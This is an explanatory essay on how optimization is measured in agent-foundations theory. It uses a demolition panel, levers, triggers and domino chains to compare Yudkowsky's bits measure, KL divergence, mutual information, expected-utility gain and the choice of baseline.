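# Where the optimization lies when one part chooses the target and another supplies the force

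## Choosing the target and supplying the force

In agent foundations, the branch of AI safety theory that studies goal-directed systems in general, optimization means steering the future into a small region of what could have happened. This closely follows the short definition in *Optimization*, a terminology page from the research group Dovetail, which adds that researchers do not agree on an exact definition. In many systems that optimize in this sense, one part determines which outcome occurs and another supplies the energy, money or labour that brings it about.

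A demolition panel has eight switches, each of which fires the charge in one of eight condemned buildings. The operator wants to bring down building 5 and presses switch 5, which takes a few thousandths of a joule. The fifty kilograms of high explosive in the building then release about two hundred million joules. The operator's choice alone determines which building falls, but nearly all the energy comes from the explosive. Which part did the optimizing, and how much optimization was there?

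The finger is the selector, the part of a system whose state settles which possible outcome occurs. The charge is an amplifier, a part that turns a small input into a larger output, and specifically a power amplifier, because it adds energy without choosing further among outcomes. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) illustrates this with a crane. The driver's work on the control handle only moves switch gear. The power to lift the load comes from a separate, abundant source, and the handle controls its flow.

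### Counting bits

These labels name the part that chose, but they put no number on the choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a number in two blog posts of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. His measure needs three ingredients:

- The outcome space is the set of results among which the selection takes place. On the panel it has eight members, one for each building that might fall.
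- The preference ordering ranks those results from best to worst. The operator ranks the fall of building 5 first and does not care about the order of the other seven.
- The baseline is a probability distribution over the outcomes that describes what to expect without any optimization. Here the baseline is a blind press, which gives every building a chance of one in eight. (The choice of baseline matters a good deal: if it were an untouched panel, the fall of any building at all would be a great surprise.)

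The calculation then gives the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred. If the outcomes are not equally likely, the total baseline probability of the outcomes that rank at least as high replaces that fraction.

When building 5 falls, no other outcome ranks as high. The fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one is therefore 1/8, and −log₂(1/8) = 3, so the operator's success amounts to 3 bits of optimization. Each bit halves the outcome space, or the baseline probability, and three halvings narrow eight possible buildings to one. Yudkowsky's benchmark is 20 bits, which corresponds to hitting a one-in-a-million target.

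Now suppose that any of buildings 5 to 8 would do, perhaps because the developer needs only one cleared lot on that side of the road. Four outcomes are then at least as good as the fall of building 5, so the fraction is 4/8 and the measure gives 1 bit. The operator's finger makes the same movement and the same building falls, but the measure drops from 3 bits to 1 because a random press would have satisfied the operator half the time.

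Partial success is measured the same way. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such proposals, gives the example of the second-best outcome out of eight, which scores 2 bits because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. The review also extends the measure to actions. An action can lead to several outcomes, so its optimization power is the average of their bits, weighted by how likely the action makes each one. An operator who wants building 5 and hits switch 5 nine times in ten averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits, because hitting any of the other seven switches scores zero.

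An observer could invent the preference ordering after seeing the outcome. Yudkowsky raised this worry himself, using a coin as his example. Any particular string of thirty flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so an observer could claim afterwards that a mind wanted the string that came up, and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. He answered that an observer should infer a preference only if it improves prediction enough to justify supposing a mind that has it. Someone who sees building 2 fall and concludes that the operator wanted it to fall has learned something only if that guess also helps to predict the next job. Yudkowsky also conceded that nobody can compute the figure exactly outside small formal problems, and offered it as an ideal for rougher estimates to approximate.

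### Two quantities that need no ranking

Two older measures from information theory need no preference ordering and recur in work on optimization. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution departs from another. *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (2021) calculates it by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome, weighting that logarithm by the outcome's probability in the first distribution, and adding up the results. *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) calls the second distribution the "reference distribution", which on the panel is the baseline.

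If the operator is reliable, the actual distribution puts probability 1 on building 5, and the baseline puts 1/8 there. The other seven buildings add nothing to the sum, which is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits. This equals Yudkowsky's figure, but partly by coincidence, as a few variations on the example show.

| What happens at the panel | Yudkowsky's measure (average bits) | KL divergence from a blind press (bits) |
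|---|---|---|
| Operator wants building 5 and always fires it | 3 | 3 |
| Any of buildings 5 to 8 will do; operator always fires 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Any of buildings 5 to 8 will do; operator draws lots among them | 1 | 1 |
| Operator wants building 5 and hits it nine times in ten | 2.7 | 2.25 |
| Operator wants building 5 but misreads the label and always fires 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Lightning fires one charge at random; the operator wanted building 5 | 0.375 | 0 |

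The misread-label row shows most clearly what KL divergence leaves out. An operator who reliably destroys the wrong building moves the world as far from the baseline as one who destroys the right building, so the KL divergence is the same. It measures how sharply the actual distribution narrows, regardless of preferences. Judging whether the resulting outcomes are worth having requires a ranking.

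The other quantity is mutual information, the number of bits that the value of one variable reveals about another. *A visual introduction to information theory (2022)* explains that a fact carries more bits the more possibilities it rules out. An onlooker who cannot see the panel, and knows only that the next job is equally likely to be at any of the eight buildings, has 3 bits of uncertainty. If a colleague tells her which switch the operator is about to press, she can rule out seven buildings, so the mutual information between switch and building is 3 bits. If all eight switches were connected to building 2, learning the switch would give her no information about the building, and the mutual information would be 0.

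Mutual information is a special case of KL divergence: the divergence of the joint distribution of two variables from the distribution they would have if they were independent (*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*). On a working panel, eight combinations of switch and building can occur, each with probability 1/8. If switch and building were independent, all 64 combinations could occur, each with probability 1/64. The ratio of these probabilities is 8 for every combination that occurs on the working panel, so the mutual information is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

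Mutual information can also be calculated for each part separately, which Yudkowsky's number cannot. Suppose the firm tosses a coin before each job to decide whether to pack fifty or a hundred kilograms of explosive into every building. The coin reveals a lot about the noise and dust but nothing about which building will fall, so the mutual information between the amount of explosive and the building is 0 bits, against 3 for the switch. These figures come close to expressing that the operator's finger, rather than the explosive, chose the building. But mutual information depends on the target varying between jobs. If the operator has orders to fire building 5 every time, the onlooker already knows which building will fall, so the switch's mutual information with the building drops to zero, while the KL divergence from a blind press stays at 3 bits.

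### Large effects and narrow choices

A large effect and a narrow choice can each occur without the other. When the lightning sets off one of the eight charges, a building collapses and two hundred million joules go into rubble, heat and noise, but the distribution over buildings is exactly the baseline, so the KL divergence is zero. One strike in eight will happen to bring down building 5, and Yudkowsky's formula then gives 3 bits for that event, which is a reason to read the formula as a measure of surprise. A single fluke can look identical to a skilled act, so only the average over many strikes, 0.375 bits, shows how little the lightning steers.

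In the reverse case, the selection is large and the force is small. Suppose a geologist finds one marked grain in a bucket of a million grains of sand and lifts it out with tweezers. Her selection is about 20 bits, nearly seven times the operator's 3, and she does roughly a millionth of a joule of work on the grain. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby gives a more extreme example, in which someone wants to find one particular atom in the visible universe, by his reckoning one out of about 10⁷³. Examining the atoms one at a time would take far too long to be practical. If the searcher could instead ask which half of the atoms includes the right one, then repeat the question within that half, about 243 questions would be enough. At one question per second, the search would take just over four minutes. This selection is about eighty times as large as the operator's, and it changes only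 what the searcher knows.

The stakes can also be enormous when the choice is between only two options. Yudkowsky described a single switch, set to 0 or 1, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch to 1 is one bit of optimization. Physically, it requires shedding one bit of entropy, and a single photon of waste heat would be enough. The number of bits doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to people, since everyone would care more about that one bit than about the geologist's twenty.

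If the count of bits leaves out force, force has to be accounted for elsewhere, because people with more of it reach more of their goals. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things, and asked what distinguishes them from what Yudkowsky was measuring. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits. In *Optimization* he had suggested dividing the bits by the resources spent, so that intelligence means efficient optimization. By that measure, the explosive counts as one of the resources spent.

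That reply works for comparing one optimizing process with another. It is less help in a system with two parts, because the 3 bits measure the fall of building 5 and don't show how to divide the optimization between the operator and the charge. Without the charge, pressing switch 5 would not bring the building down. A reader of *Optimization* similarly pointed out that the same person will build a much better vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard than on a desert island, and asked how much of the result is really theirs. Yudkowsky answered that this was why he wrote of "optimization processes" rather than just "optimizers", since a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science as well as a crew. Dovetail uses "optimizer" only for a region of a system to which the system's optimization can be attributed, and says only that such an attribution may be possible.

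### Roles belong to a part within a system

The answer depends largely on where one draws the boundary. Ashby noted that a crane's designer and its user hold opposite views of whether it amplifies anything, and he thought both were right. The designer counts all the power supplied, including the coal, and finds that no more comes out than went in. The user compares the effort on the handle with the weight lifted and sees amplification.

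The role of selector shifts in the same way. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, gave the example of a large firm's personnel manager. Within the hiring office, the manager selects staff from a crowd of applicants. In the wider firm, the manager is the one selected, and the directors who made that choice influenced every later hire without meeting any applicants. Ashby concluded from cases like this that a machine could amplify selection as well as power.

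A part can also be a selector in one system and an amplifier in another. In a system of a finger, a panel and eight charges, the finger is the selector. In the operator's arm, one step earlier, the nerve impulse is the selector. It carries very little energy, but it triggers a muscle, which pushes with stored chemical energy. In that system, the finger that chose building 5 is at the output end of an amplifier.

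## Levers, triggers and chain reactions

The explosive in building 5 releases roughly fifty billion times the energy that the operator's finger puts into the switch. Devices can magnify a person's effort in different ways. A lever multiplies force but adds no energy. A trigger releases stored energy, and in a chain reaction each release sets off the next. These devices also differ in how much they leave the user to decide. One way to gauge this is to count distinguishable settings, meaning the actions a user can take that lead to results that can be told apart.

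### Levers

Suppose a crowbar's pivot is ten times closer to the load than to the user's hand. The user pushes down with 100 newtons, about the weight of a ten-kilogram sack, and moves the handle one metre. The short end pushes up with 1,000 newtons but moves only a tenth of a metre, because both ends swing through the same angle and the short end is nearer the pivot. Work is force times distance, so the user puts in 100 × 1 = 100 joules and the load receives 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 joules. The crowbar multiplies the force by ten but adds no energy. A real crowbar bends and rubs a little, so the load receives slightly less energy than the user puts in.

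The user still controls the whole movement. The load rises when the hand goes down and stops when the hand stops. Someone who can place the handle to the nearest millimetre can set the load at about a thousand different heights. Those heights are only a tenth of a millimetre apart, so a person measuring with an ordinary ruler could distinguish only about a hundred.

The drawback is that all the energy has to come from the user. To put two hundred million joules into a building with a steady push of 100 newtons, the user would have to push the handle two thousand kilometres.

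### Triggers

An electric kettle gives a rough idea of the gain from an ordinary trigger. Pressing its switch might take a force of 3 newtons over 4 millimetres, or 0.012 joules. Heating a litre of water from 20 °C to boiling takes about 335,000 joules, so the energy gain is about 28 million. If the switch were stiffer and took three times as much energy to press, the gain would still be more than nine million.

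Pressing a kettle's switch twice as hard does not boil the water faster. The energy comes from the mains, and the finger only closes the circuit, so the output need not be proportional to the input. With half as much water in the kettle, the same press releases half as much energy, and with the kettle unplugged it releases none. The gain is therefore a property of the switch and its supply together.

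A person using a kettle can turn it on or off and choose when to do so. An electric hob with nine marks on its dial can use the same mains supply, and turning the dial takes about as little effort as pressing the kettle's switch, but the cook can choose among nine settings. Philosophers of science use the term "causal specificity" to describe how finely changes in a cause map onto different effects.

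### The stoker's two stages

Triggers can seem to break a rule that levers obey, that a machine gives out no more work than its operator puts in. A single stoker with a shovel, for example, can keep every wheel in a factory turning. Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* describes imaginary medieval engineers who know the lever, the cog and the pulley, and who wrongly conclude from this rule that no machine can amplify a man's power.

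The process has two stages. First, the stoker's work raises coal into the furnace. Then the coal burns, and the heat makes steam that turns the wheels. Energy is conserved in both stages, but each stage uses a separate supply of energy, and the amount used in one does not determine the amount used in the other.

A stoker does about 49 joules of work to lift five kilograms of coal by one metre. Burning that coal releases about 135 million joules. An old steam engine that turns a tenth of this into work delivers 13.5 million joules to the wheels, roughly 275,000 times what the stoker put in, and the rest leaves as heat. If he shovelled five kilograms of gravel instead, he would do the same work and the wheels would stop. Ashby gives a smaller ratio of ten thousand, for a modern workman who has a thousand horsepower available and supplies about a tenth of one horsepower from his muscles.

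The stoker partly controls how fast the factory runs by deciding how much coal goes in and when. He doesn't choose which machines the engine drives, since that depends on the belts and shafts. Ashby illustrates this with a second example, an engineer who wants to raise ore from the bottom of a mine shaft. The engineer finds a system that will run from low entropy to high by itself (entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become unavailable for work). He couples it to the ore with pistons and ropes, so that the low-entropy state goes with "ore down" and the high-entropy state with "ore up", and lets it run. The fuel supplies the energy to lift the ore, but the same fire could have pumped water if he had connected it differently.

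(Ashby meant the stoker as a model for machines that amplify selection, as when a gardener picks a sieve and the sieve picks out the stones.)

### Mayer and Maxwell on small causes

Robert Mayer, a German physician, was among the first to state that energy is conserved. He called energy "force", and his 1842 paper, in the English translation that Cosmovisions quotes, identifies forces with causes and holds that a cause c equals its effect e, or c = e. His short 1876 essay *Über Auslösung* ("On Release") observes that many natural processes begin only when an impulse sets them going, and that the impulse need not equal what follows. When a spark sets off a barrel of gunpowder, c = e still holds for the powder, because its chemical energy before the explosion equals the energy that comes out. The spark is a cause in another sense, and its size has almost no bearing on the size of the explosion.

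The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had made a similar point three years earlier, in his *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* (1873). He called a system unstable when an infinitely small change in its present state can produce a finite difference in its state a finite time later. Like a device with a trigger, such a system holds potential energy that cannot start turning into motion until the system reaches a certain configuration. Getting it there takes work, sometimes an infinitesimal amount, and in general this work "bears no definite proportion to the energy developed". His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest, a word that starts a war, and a spore that blights a potato crop.

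Whoever provides the small cause has more choice in some of these examples than in others. A spark in a dry forest can only start a fire or not. Maxwell also compared life's turning points to a watershed, where an imperceptible deviation determines which of two valleys a traveller goes down. If the balanced rock sits on such a ridge, a shepherd who pushes it can choose the left valley or the right, which is one bit of selection whatever the rock weighs.

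Instability is a problem for anyone who wants to use it, because frost or a gust of wind can move the rock as easily as a shepherd can. If many small causes can release the energy, the user's choice is only one of several things that might determine the outcome. Maxwell wrote that chemists cared less about predicting when gun-cotton, an explosive made from treated cotton, would go off by itself than about finding a kind that had never done so in given circumstances, even with small irregularities in manufacture and storage. A demolition charge must likewise withstand knocks and changes of temperature but respond to the detonator, or the panel's eight switches would not reliably determine which building falls.

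Maxwell applied the same division of labour to the mind. He took the conservation of energy to imply that an animal's soul is like a ship's steersman rather than the mainspring that drives a watch. He wrote that its function is "not to produce, but to regulate and direct" the animal's powers. He was arguing about free will, but his distinction is close to the one between a selector and a power amplifier.

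In an 1879 letter to the scientist Francis Galton, reproduced in *Letter to Galton* on the website The Information Philosopher, Maxwell considered whether steering takes any energy. Earlier theories, he wrote, had left the will a small but finite amount of "trigger-work" to do. The French mathematician Joseph Boussinesq had reduced that amount to zero, but only by requiring certain constants to take mathematically exact values, which Maxwell expected to prove "very expensive". Practical switches need some work to operate, since anything could set off a switch that needed none. The kettle's switch takes 0.012 joules.

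Maxwell also thought that such unstable points are isolated and make up no appreciable part of a person's life, so most small pushes have only small effects. He wrote that all great results of human effort depend on using these states when they occur. Even someone with only one button to press therefore has an important choice about when to press it.

### Chain reactions

In a chain reaction, each event releases energy and triggers more events. If each event triggers k others, a single event leads to k events in the first generation, k² in the second and kⁿ in the nth. With k = 2, the tenth generation has 1,024 events and the eightieth has about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of molecules in 36 grams of water.

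Most of this growth depends on k. With k = 1.5, the eightieth generation has about 10¹⁴ events, ten billion times fewer. With k = 1 there is a single event in every generation, and with an average k of 0.9 the chain almost certainly dies out long before the eightieth. Starting with two events instead of one merely doubles every later generation, which, if k is 2, has the same effect as starting one generation earlier. The value of k depends on how the material is arranged, so the arrangement matters far more than the strength of the first push. (The formula also stops applying once the stored energy runs low.)

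In a row of dominoes, each topples only one other, so k is 1, but the energy released still grows if each domino is larger than the one before. The physicist Lorne Whitehead described such a row in 1983. Futility Closet's *The Bigger They Are* (2022) gives the figures. The row had thirteen dominoes, the first less than ten millimetres high and the last 64 times as tall. Whitehead tipped the first with a piece of cotton, putting in 0.024 microjoules, and the last released 51 joules, about two billion times as much.

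A separate calculation suggests this figure is plausible. If all the dominoes have the same proportions, a domino's weight grows as the cube of its height and its centre of gravity falls a distance proportional to its height, so the energy it releases grows as the fourth power of its height. A domino 64 times as tall therefore releases 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, times as much energy. The rest of the gain comes from the first domino, which is itself a trigger. If it is eight times as tall as it is thick, tipping it to the balance point raises its centre of gravity by about 0.4% of its height. The centre of gravity then falls by about 44% of the height, so the domino releases roughly 113 times the energy needed to tip it. Multiplying the two factors gives about 1.9 billion.

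Physics World's *How many dominoes will topple a cathedral tower* describes a repeat of Whitehead's demonstration by Stephen Morris of the University of Toronto, also with thirteen dominoes. Each was 1.5 times as tall as the last, and the final block weighed 45 kilograms. Morris also claimed a gain of two billion. But Whitehead's dominoes grew by only about 1.41 times per step, so over twelve steps Morris's gain should be about seventeen times larger than Whitehead's if the blocks have similar shapes. Morris may have been repeating Whitehead's figure, so it is not good evidence of an independent measurement. Vanderbilt University's *Dominoes For Chain Reaction*, a classroom demonstration with nine dominoes, puts the gain at (3/2)⁴ per step, or about 431,000 over eight steps.

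Physics World reports a theoretical analysis in which the physicist Van Leeuwen found that a domino can topple one up to twice its own height. The accepted limit had been 1.5 times. Reaching two would require a floor with very high friction and dominoes with lubricated faces. Smithsonian Magazine's *Just Twenty-Nine Dominoes Could Knock Down the Empire State Building* relays Morris's estimate for a chain in which each domino is 1.5 times as tall as the one before. If the first were five millimetres tall, the twenty-ninth would be about 426 metres tall, higher than the building's roof.

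Like the stoker's wheels, the falling dominoes draw on a second source of energy. Whoever stood the largest domino on end supplied the energy it released when it fell, and the piece of cotton only triggered that release.

With a single row, the person holding the cotton chose only whether the dominoes fell and when. A much harder push would have made hardly any difference to the last domino, which falls from the same height either way. With eight rows side by side, the person could also choose which one to start, and would have the same 3 bits of choice as the operator at the demolition panel. A fork in a row would bring down more dominoes but give the person no more choice, since both branches would fall. Making the rows longer wouldn't add any choice either.

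### Choices made at installation

Public domino displays often have thousands of pieces that fall to reveal a picture. A guest of honour may tip the first one, but the builders have already determined the picture. The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes fits this case. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) defines triggering causes as events that an effect regularly follows, and structuring causes as those that explain why a given trigger produces the effect it does. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

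Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. This fully describes the trigger and the mechanism, but it doesn't explain why somebody connected the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace or the doorbell. Perhaps an open door cools the house or lets the dog out in warm weather, or perhaps the wiring is a joke. *Metaphysical worries*, a philosophical reply about how intentions cause actions, applies the distinction to behaviour. The triggering cause explains why a movement happens at a certain time, and the structuring cause explains why it is one kind of movement rather than another.

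A structuring cause can be a system's present wiring or the earlier event that produced it. Philosophy by the Way (2013), a blog that quotes Dretske's 1988 book, gives the example of a thermostat that turns on a furnace. One can explain the link between the two by pointing to the wires as they are now or to the electrician who installed them.

Suppose the demolition firm replaces its panel with a single button, an engineer runs a cable from it to building 5, and the winner of a raffle gets to press it. The building would stay standing if nobody pressed the button, but the winner may not even know which building will fall. The engineer made that 3-bit selection when she ran the cable to one of eight buildings. The winner decides only whether and when to set off the charge, and if the firm has also fixed the time and the winner presses on cue, hardly anything remains to decide. If the engineer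 had connected the cable to a motion sensor instead, a passing fox could set off the charge without choosing anything.

Installing a device doesn't always fix its target. An engineer can wire eight switches to eight buildings, one switch to each, in 40,320 different ways. Picking one of them is a selection of about 15.3 bits, far more than the engineer made with the red button. But this selection only settles which switch brings down which building, and the operator can still choose any of the buildings, provided the switches are labeled correctly. So the amount of selection in a device's design doesn't determine whether its user can choose the target.

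Learning, Dretske's main interest, can be a structuring cause without any wires or engineer. Lockery and Stich describe his example of a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. At first the light has no particular effect on the rat's movements. After enough rewards, the internal state that accompanies the light comes to produce lever-pressing. From then on the light triggers each press, but the history of rewards explains why it leads to pressing rather than some other movement. The experimenter chose the rule for giving rewards, and the training connected the internal state to lever-pressing.

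Finding the structuring cause does not prove that anybody made a choice. If a flood shorted the cables so that the red button fired building 5, the flood would be a structuring cause, but it would not have chosen the target. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* raises a related objection to Dretske's theory. Dretske compared a thermostat that turns on a furnace because the room is cold with a duke who stands up because the queen has entered. The article argues that "because" refers to a different relation in each case, and that Dutch has separate words for them, *oorzaak* for a cause and *reden* for a reason. The duke, unlike the thermostat, can consider whether to act. Similarly, either a flood or an engineer could explain why the button is connected to building 5, but only the engineer would have a reason for connecting it.

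A choice made in advance also reflects only what the installer knew at the time. The garage door will open on a hot afternoon even if the owner is away and would rather keep it shut. If the developer decides overnight to keep building 5 and demolish building 3 instead, the operator at the eight-switch panel can press switch 3 in the morning, but the raffle winner's button will still bring down building 5 unless somebody moves the cable.

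## What measures of optimization record when the force grows

Suppose the demolition firm with the eight-switch panel puts a larger charge at every site. The old charge cleared about 1,000 square metres. The new one clears 10,000, because it also flattens the derelict sheds around each building. The operator still wants building 5 down and presses the same switch.

Two more measures respond to size. The first is the gain in expected utility. A utility function scores how good each outcome is, and expected utility is the average of those scores, weighted by probability. The developer has no use for the other seven sites, so let the utility be the number of square metres cleared at site 5. With the old charge, a blind press clears 1,000 square metres there one time in eight, for an average of 125. A reliable operator gets 1,000, so the gain is 875. The second measure is counterfactual impact,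 which is how much the world differs from how it would have been without the action. On the panel, this can be the ground cleared anywhere in town, compared with a morning when nobody touches a switch.

| Measure | Old charge, building 5 falls | New charge, building 5 falls | New charge, operator misreads the label and fires building 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's measure (bits) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
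| KL divergence from a blind press (bits) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected utility gain over a blind press (m² at site 5) | 875 | 8,750 | −1,250 |
| Counterfactual impact (m² cleared anywhere) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The larger charge does not change the first two rows, because it affects neither the probabilities nor the operator's ranking of the eight buildings. The values in the other two rows rise tenfold. When the operator fires the charge in the wrong building, counterfactual impact and KL divergence both stay the same.

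### How hard and how good

Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that Yudkowsky's bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He saw nothing to fear in an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. He suggested taking the measures of how little an AI changes the world, from his own work on "reduced impact", and using them in reverse to pick out large departures from the status quo. On the panel, that would resemble the bottom row of the table, which has the opposite fault because it gives the highest score even when the building is the wrong one.

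Several people who replied thought Armstrong had described a strength of the measure. One wrote that if a much harder search yields only a slightly better result, little optimization is possible in that direction. Another imagined a problem whose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, with half worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization reaches 0.99, and a hundred more can add at most 0.01. On this view, the value of a cleared site is part of how the problem is defined, separate from the operator's skill.

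Another reply objected that the measure ignores how hard a task is. Finding the number that must be added to x to make z is trivial, but finding true-or-false values for the variables that make a logical formula true can be extremely laborious, and nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Yet if both tasks are set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success, a pocket calculator scores as many bits as a machine that could solve any such formula. There was also a dispute about exhaustive search, which would get a perfect score if it had unlimited time. The defence was that the measure scores outcomes actually achieved, so a machine destroyed before its search finishes scores nothing.

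Yudkowsky's measure cannot distinguish a stock-market trader who cares about dollars from one who cares about the logarithm of dollars, because both rank final sums the same way. But another participant in the thread answered that the two rank gambles differently. A coin toss between $100 and $10,000 averages $5,050, so the first trader prefers it to a certain $2,000. The second trader values the toss the same as a certain $1,000 and so prefers the $2,000.

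Armstrong pressed this point two weeks later. If eight equally likely outcomes have utilities from 0 to 7, a fair coin toss between the best outcome (3 bits) and the fourth best (1 bit) averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain. Raising the utility of the best outcome to ten trillion makes the coin toss vastly better than the certain second best, but both still score 2 bits. If the utility of the second best is then raised to ten trillion minus one, the certain option becomes about twice as good as the toss, and the scores are still equal at 2 bits.

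*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) makes a similar case with two agents. One reaches the best or the third-best state with equal probability, and the other reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. A ranking alone does not determine which agent optimizes more. With eight equally likely states, Yudkowsky's formula gives the first agent about 2.21 bits and the second 1.99, but only by treating the bits as if they were utilities. Comparing the agents then means comparing expected values, which using a ranking was supposed to avoid.

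Yudkowsky partly allowed for this in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he wrote that someone who knows the utility function could ask how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. That measure handles gambles, but a larger charge would not change it. The eight possible presses keep their order when every site is ten times as large, so the best of them still scores 3 bits.

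Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, tried to put the utilities inside the formula. They took the default expected utility, counted upward from the worst outcome, and asked what fraction of it comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. On the panel this goes wrong at once. Building 5 supplies all of the blind press's 125 square metres, so the fraction is 1 and a perfect hit earns 0 bits, whichever charge the firm uses. They rejected the idea for another reason, which is that the score depends on outcomes that never happen. Add a catastrophe with zero probability and a hugely negative utility, and the score for the hit climbs from 0 towards 3 bits. (They wrote that such an outcome would drive scores towards zero, but their formula actually drives them towards Yudkowsky's figure.)

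### The baseline decides the answer

All the bit counts so far compare the operator with someone who presses a switch blindly. If the comparison is instead with an untouched panel, the baseline probability that building 5 falls is zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the hit scores infinitely many bits under both Yudkowsky's measure and KL divergence. An infinite score is useless for comparison, because an operator with eight hundred switches would get the same one.

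The usual remedy is to avoid probabilities of exactly zero. One comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described a robot that reliably tidies a room. If the room would be tidy without the robot one time in 2,048, the robot scores 11 bits. Likewise, if each charge on the panel has a one-in-a-million chance of going off by itself that morning, bringing down building 5 scores 19.9 bits. If the manufacturer improves the explosive and the chance falls to one in a billion, the operator scores 29.9 bits for the same press.

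Of the 19.9 bits, 16.9 come from a building falling at all, since the chance that some building falls by accident is eight in a million. The other 3 come from its being building 5 rather than one of the others. A person who chose to press a switch but picked which one at random would still be 16.9 bits from the untouched panel in KL divergence.

A third option is to count every state the town could be in, whether or not anything could bring it about. Divide site 5 into ten plots, each either standing or cleared, which makes 1,024 states, and suppose the developer wants as many plots cleared as possible. The old charge clears one plot. Of the 1,024 states, 1,023 are at least that good, so the hit is worth about 0.001 bits. The new charge clears all ten plots, and only one state is that good, so the hit is worth 10 bits. The operator did the same thing both times, so the difference comes entirely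 from the explosive. The switches don't affect this count either, since the result is the same whether the operator picked site 5 out of eight sites or eight hundred.

Counting unreachable states can inflate a score without limit. Armstrong, following a point made by Tim Tyler, imagined an agent that wants to print the smallest non-negative integer it can, and so prints 0. With a printer limited to ten digits, this scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores about 66, although the task is no harder. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave a more extreme example, a list containing one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break in various ways. Anything that ranks the first outcome highest would look like a superb optimizer. The commenter concluded that a measure always needs a baseline of what would otherwise have happened,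 and that people who claim to do without one have chosen one unknowingly.

People also judge optimization against their own baselines. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that a solution obvious to humans seems to them to reflect little optimization, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find it, because they take ordinary human competence for granted. If any literate employee would press the right switch 99 times in 100, the operator's success measures about 0.015 bits against that baseline.

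Some readers objected to letting a physical quantity depend on what an observer expects. One argued that if the observer knew everything, nothing would count as an optimizer. The reply was that the robot's 11 bits come from what would happen in a room without the robot, so an observer who becomes surer that such a room would stay untidy gives the robot a higher score. Someone who dislikes counterfactuals could run the comparison as an experiment, observing the same messy room once with the robot and once without.

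That experiment still requires deciding what to hold fixed. Armstrong noted that a complete description of a final state includes whether the optimizer was there, so no world with the operator is identical to one without. To compare them, one has to ignore some differences, such as who stood at the panel, and keep others, such as which building fell. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests measuring against a fixed reference agent, possibly one that does nothing.

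The choice of reference determines which part of the system gets credit. A blind press keeps the explosive, the wiring and the finger, and removes only the operator's knowledge of which switch to press, so it measures the selection. An untouched panel also removes the press. A count over all states of the town also removes the explosive's power to bring some of those states about, and it is the only one of the three references under which a larger charge adds bits.

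### The least disturbance that would do as well

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel credit Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, with a proposal that connects preferences to a measure of disturbance that ignores goals. They use KL divergence as that measure. The proposal counts as optimization only the smallest disturbance of the default that would do at least as well, in expected utility, as what actually happened.

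Suppose again that any of buildings 5 to 8 would do and the operator always chooses 5. This is 3 bits away from a blind press. Drawing lots among the four acceptable buildings would have done equally well and is only 1 bit away, so the operator gets credit for 1 bit, and the other 2 did not improve the result.

That calculation puts the default second in the KL divergence, which weights the logarithms by the new distribution's probabilities. The published formula instead minimizes D(p‖p′), with the default p first and p′ ranging over the distributions that do at least as well. The order matters a good deal, as these scores show for an operator who wants only building 5.

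| How often the operator hits building 5 | Default first (bits) | Default second (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| 99% | 5.27 | 2.89 |
| 99.9% | 8.18 | 2.99 |
| Always | infinite | 3 |

With the default first, a certain hit on building 5 scores infinitely many bits. The blind press gives each of the other buildings a one in eight chance of being hit, a certain hit on building 5 gives them none, and the ratio of 1/8 to zero has no finite logarithm. Putting the default second removes this problem, but if the default is an untouched panel, any chance of hitting building 5 then scores infinity, whereas a 90% operator scores 3.3 bits with the default first. In general, the score is infinite with the default first when an action rules out something that could have happened, and with the default second when an action makes possible something that was not. Garrabrant's idea therefore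 gives 3 bits for the operator only if the default comes second and is the blind press.

When an action lowers expected utility, the proposal gives it a negative score, equal in size to the smallest disturbance that would restore the default level. An operator who always fires building 2 could match the expected utility of a blind press by firing building 5 one time in eight, a disturbance of log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. The misread label therefore scores −0.19 bits, whereas plain KL divergence gives 3 bits.

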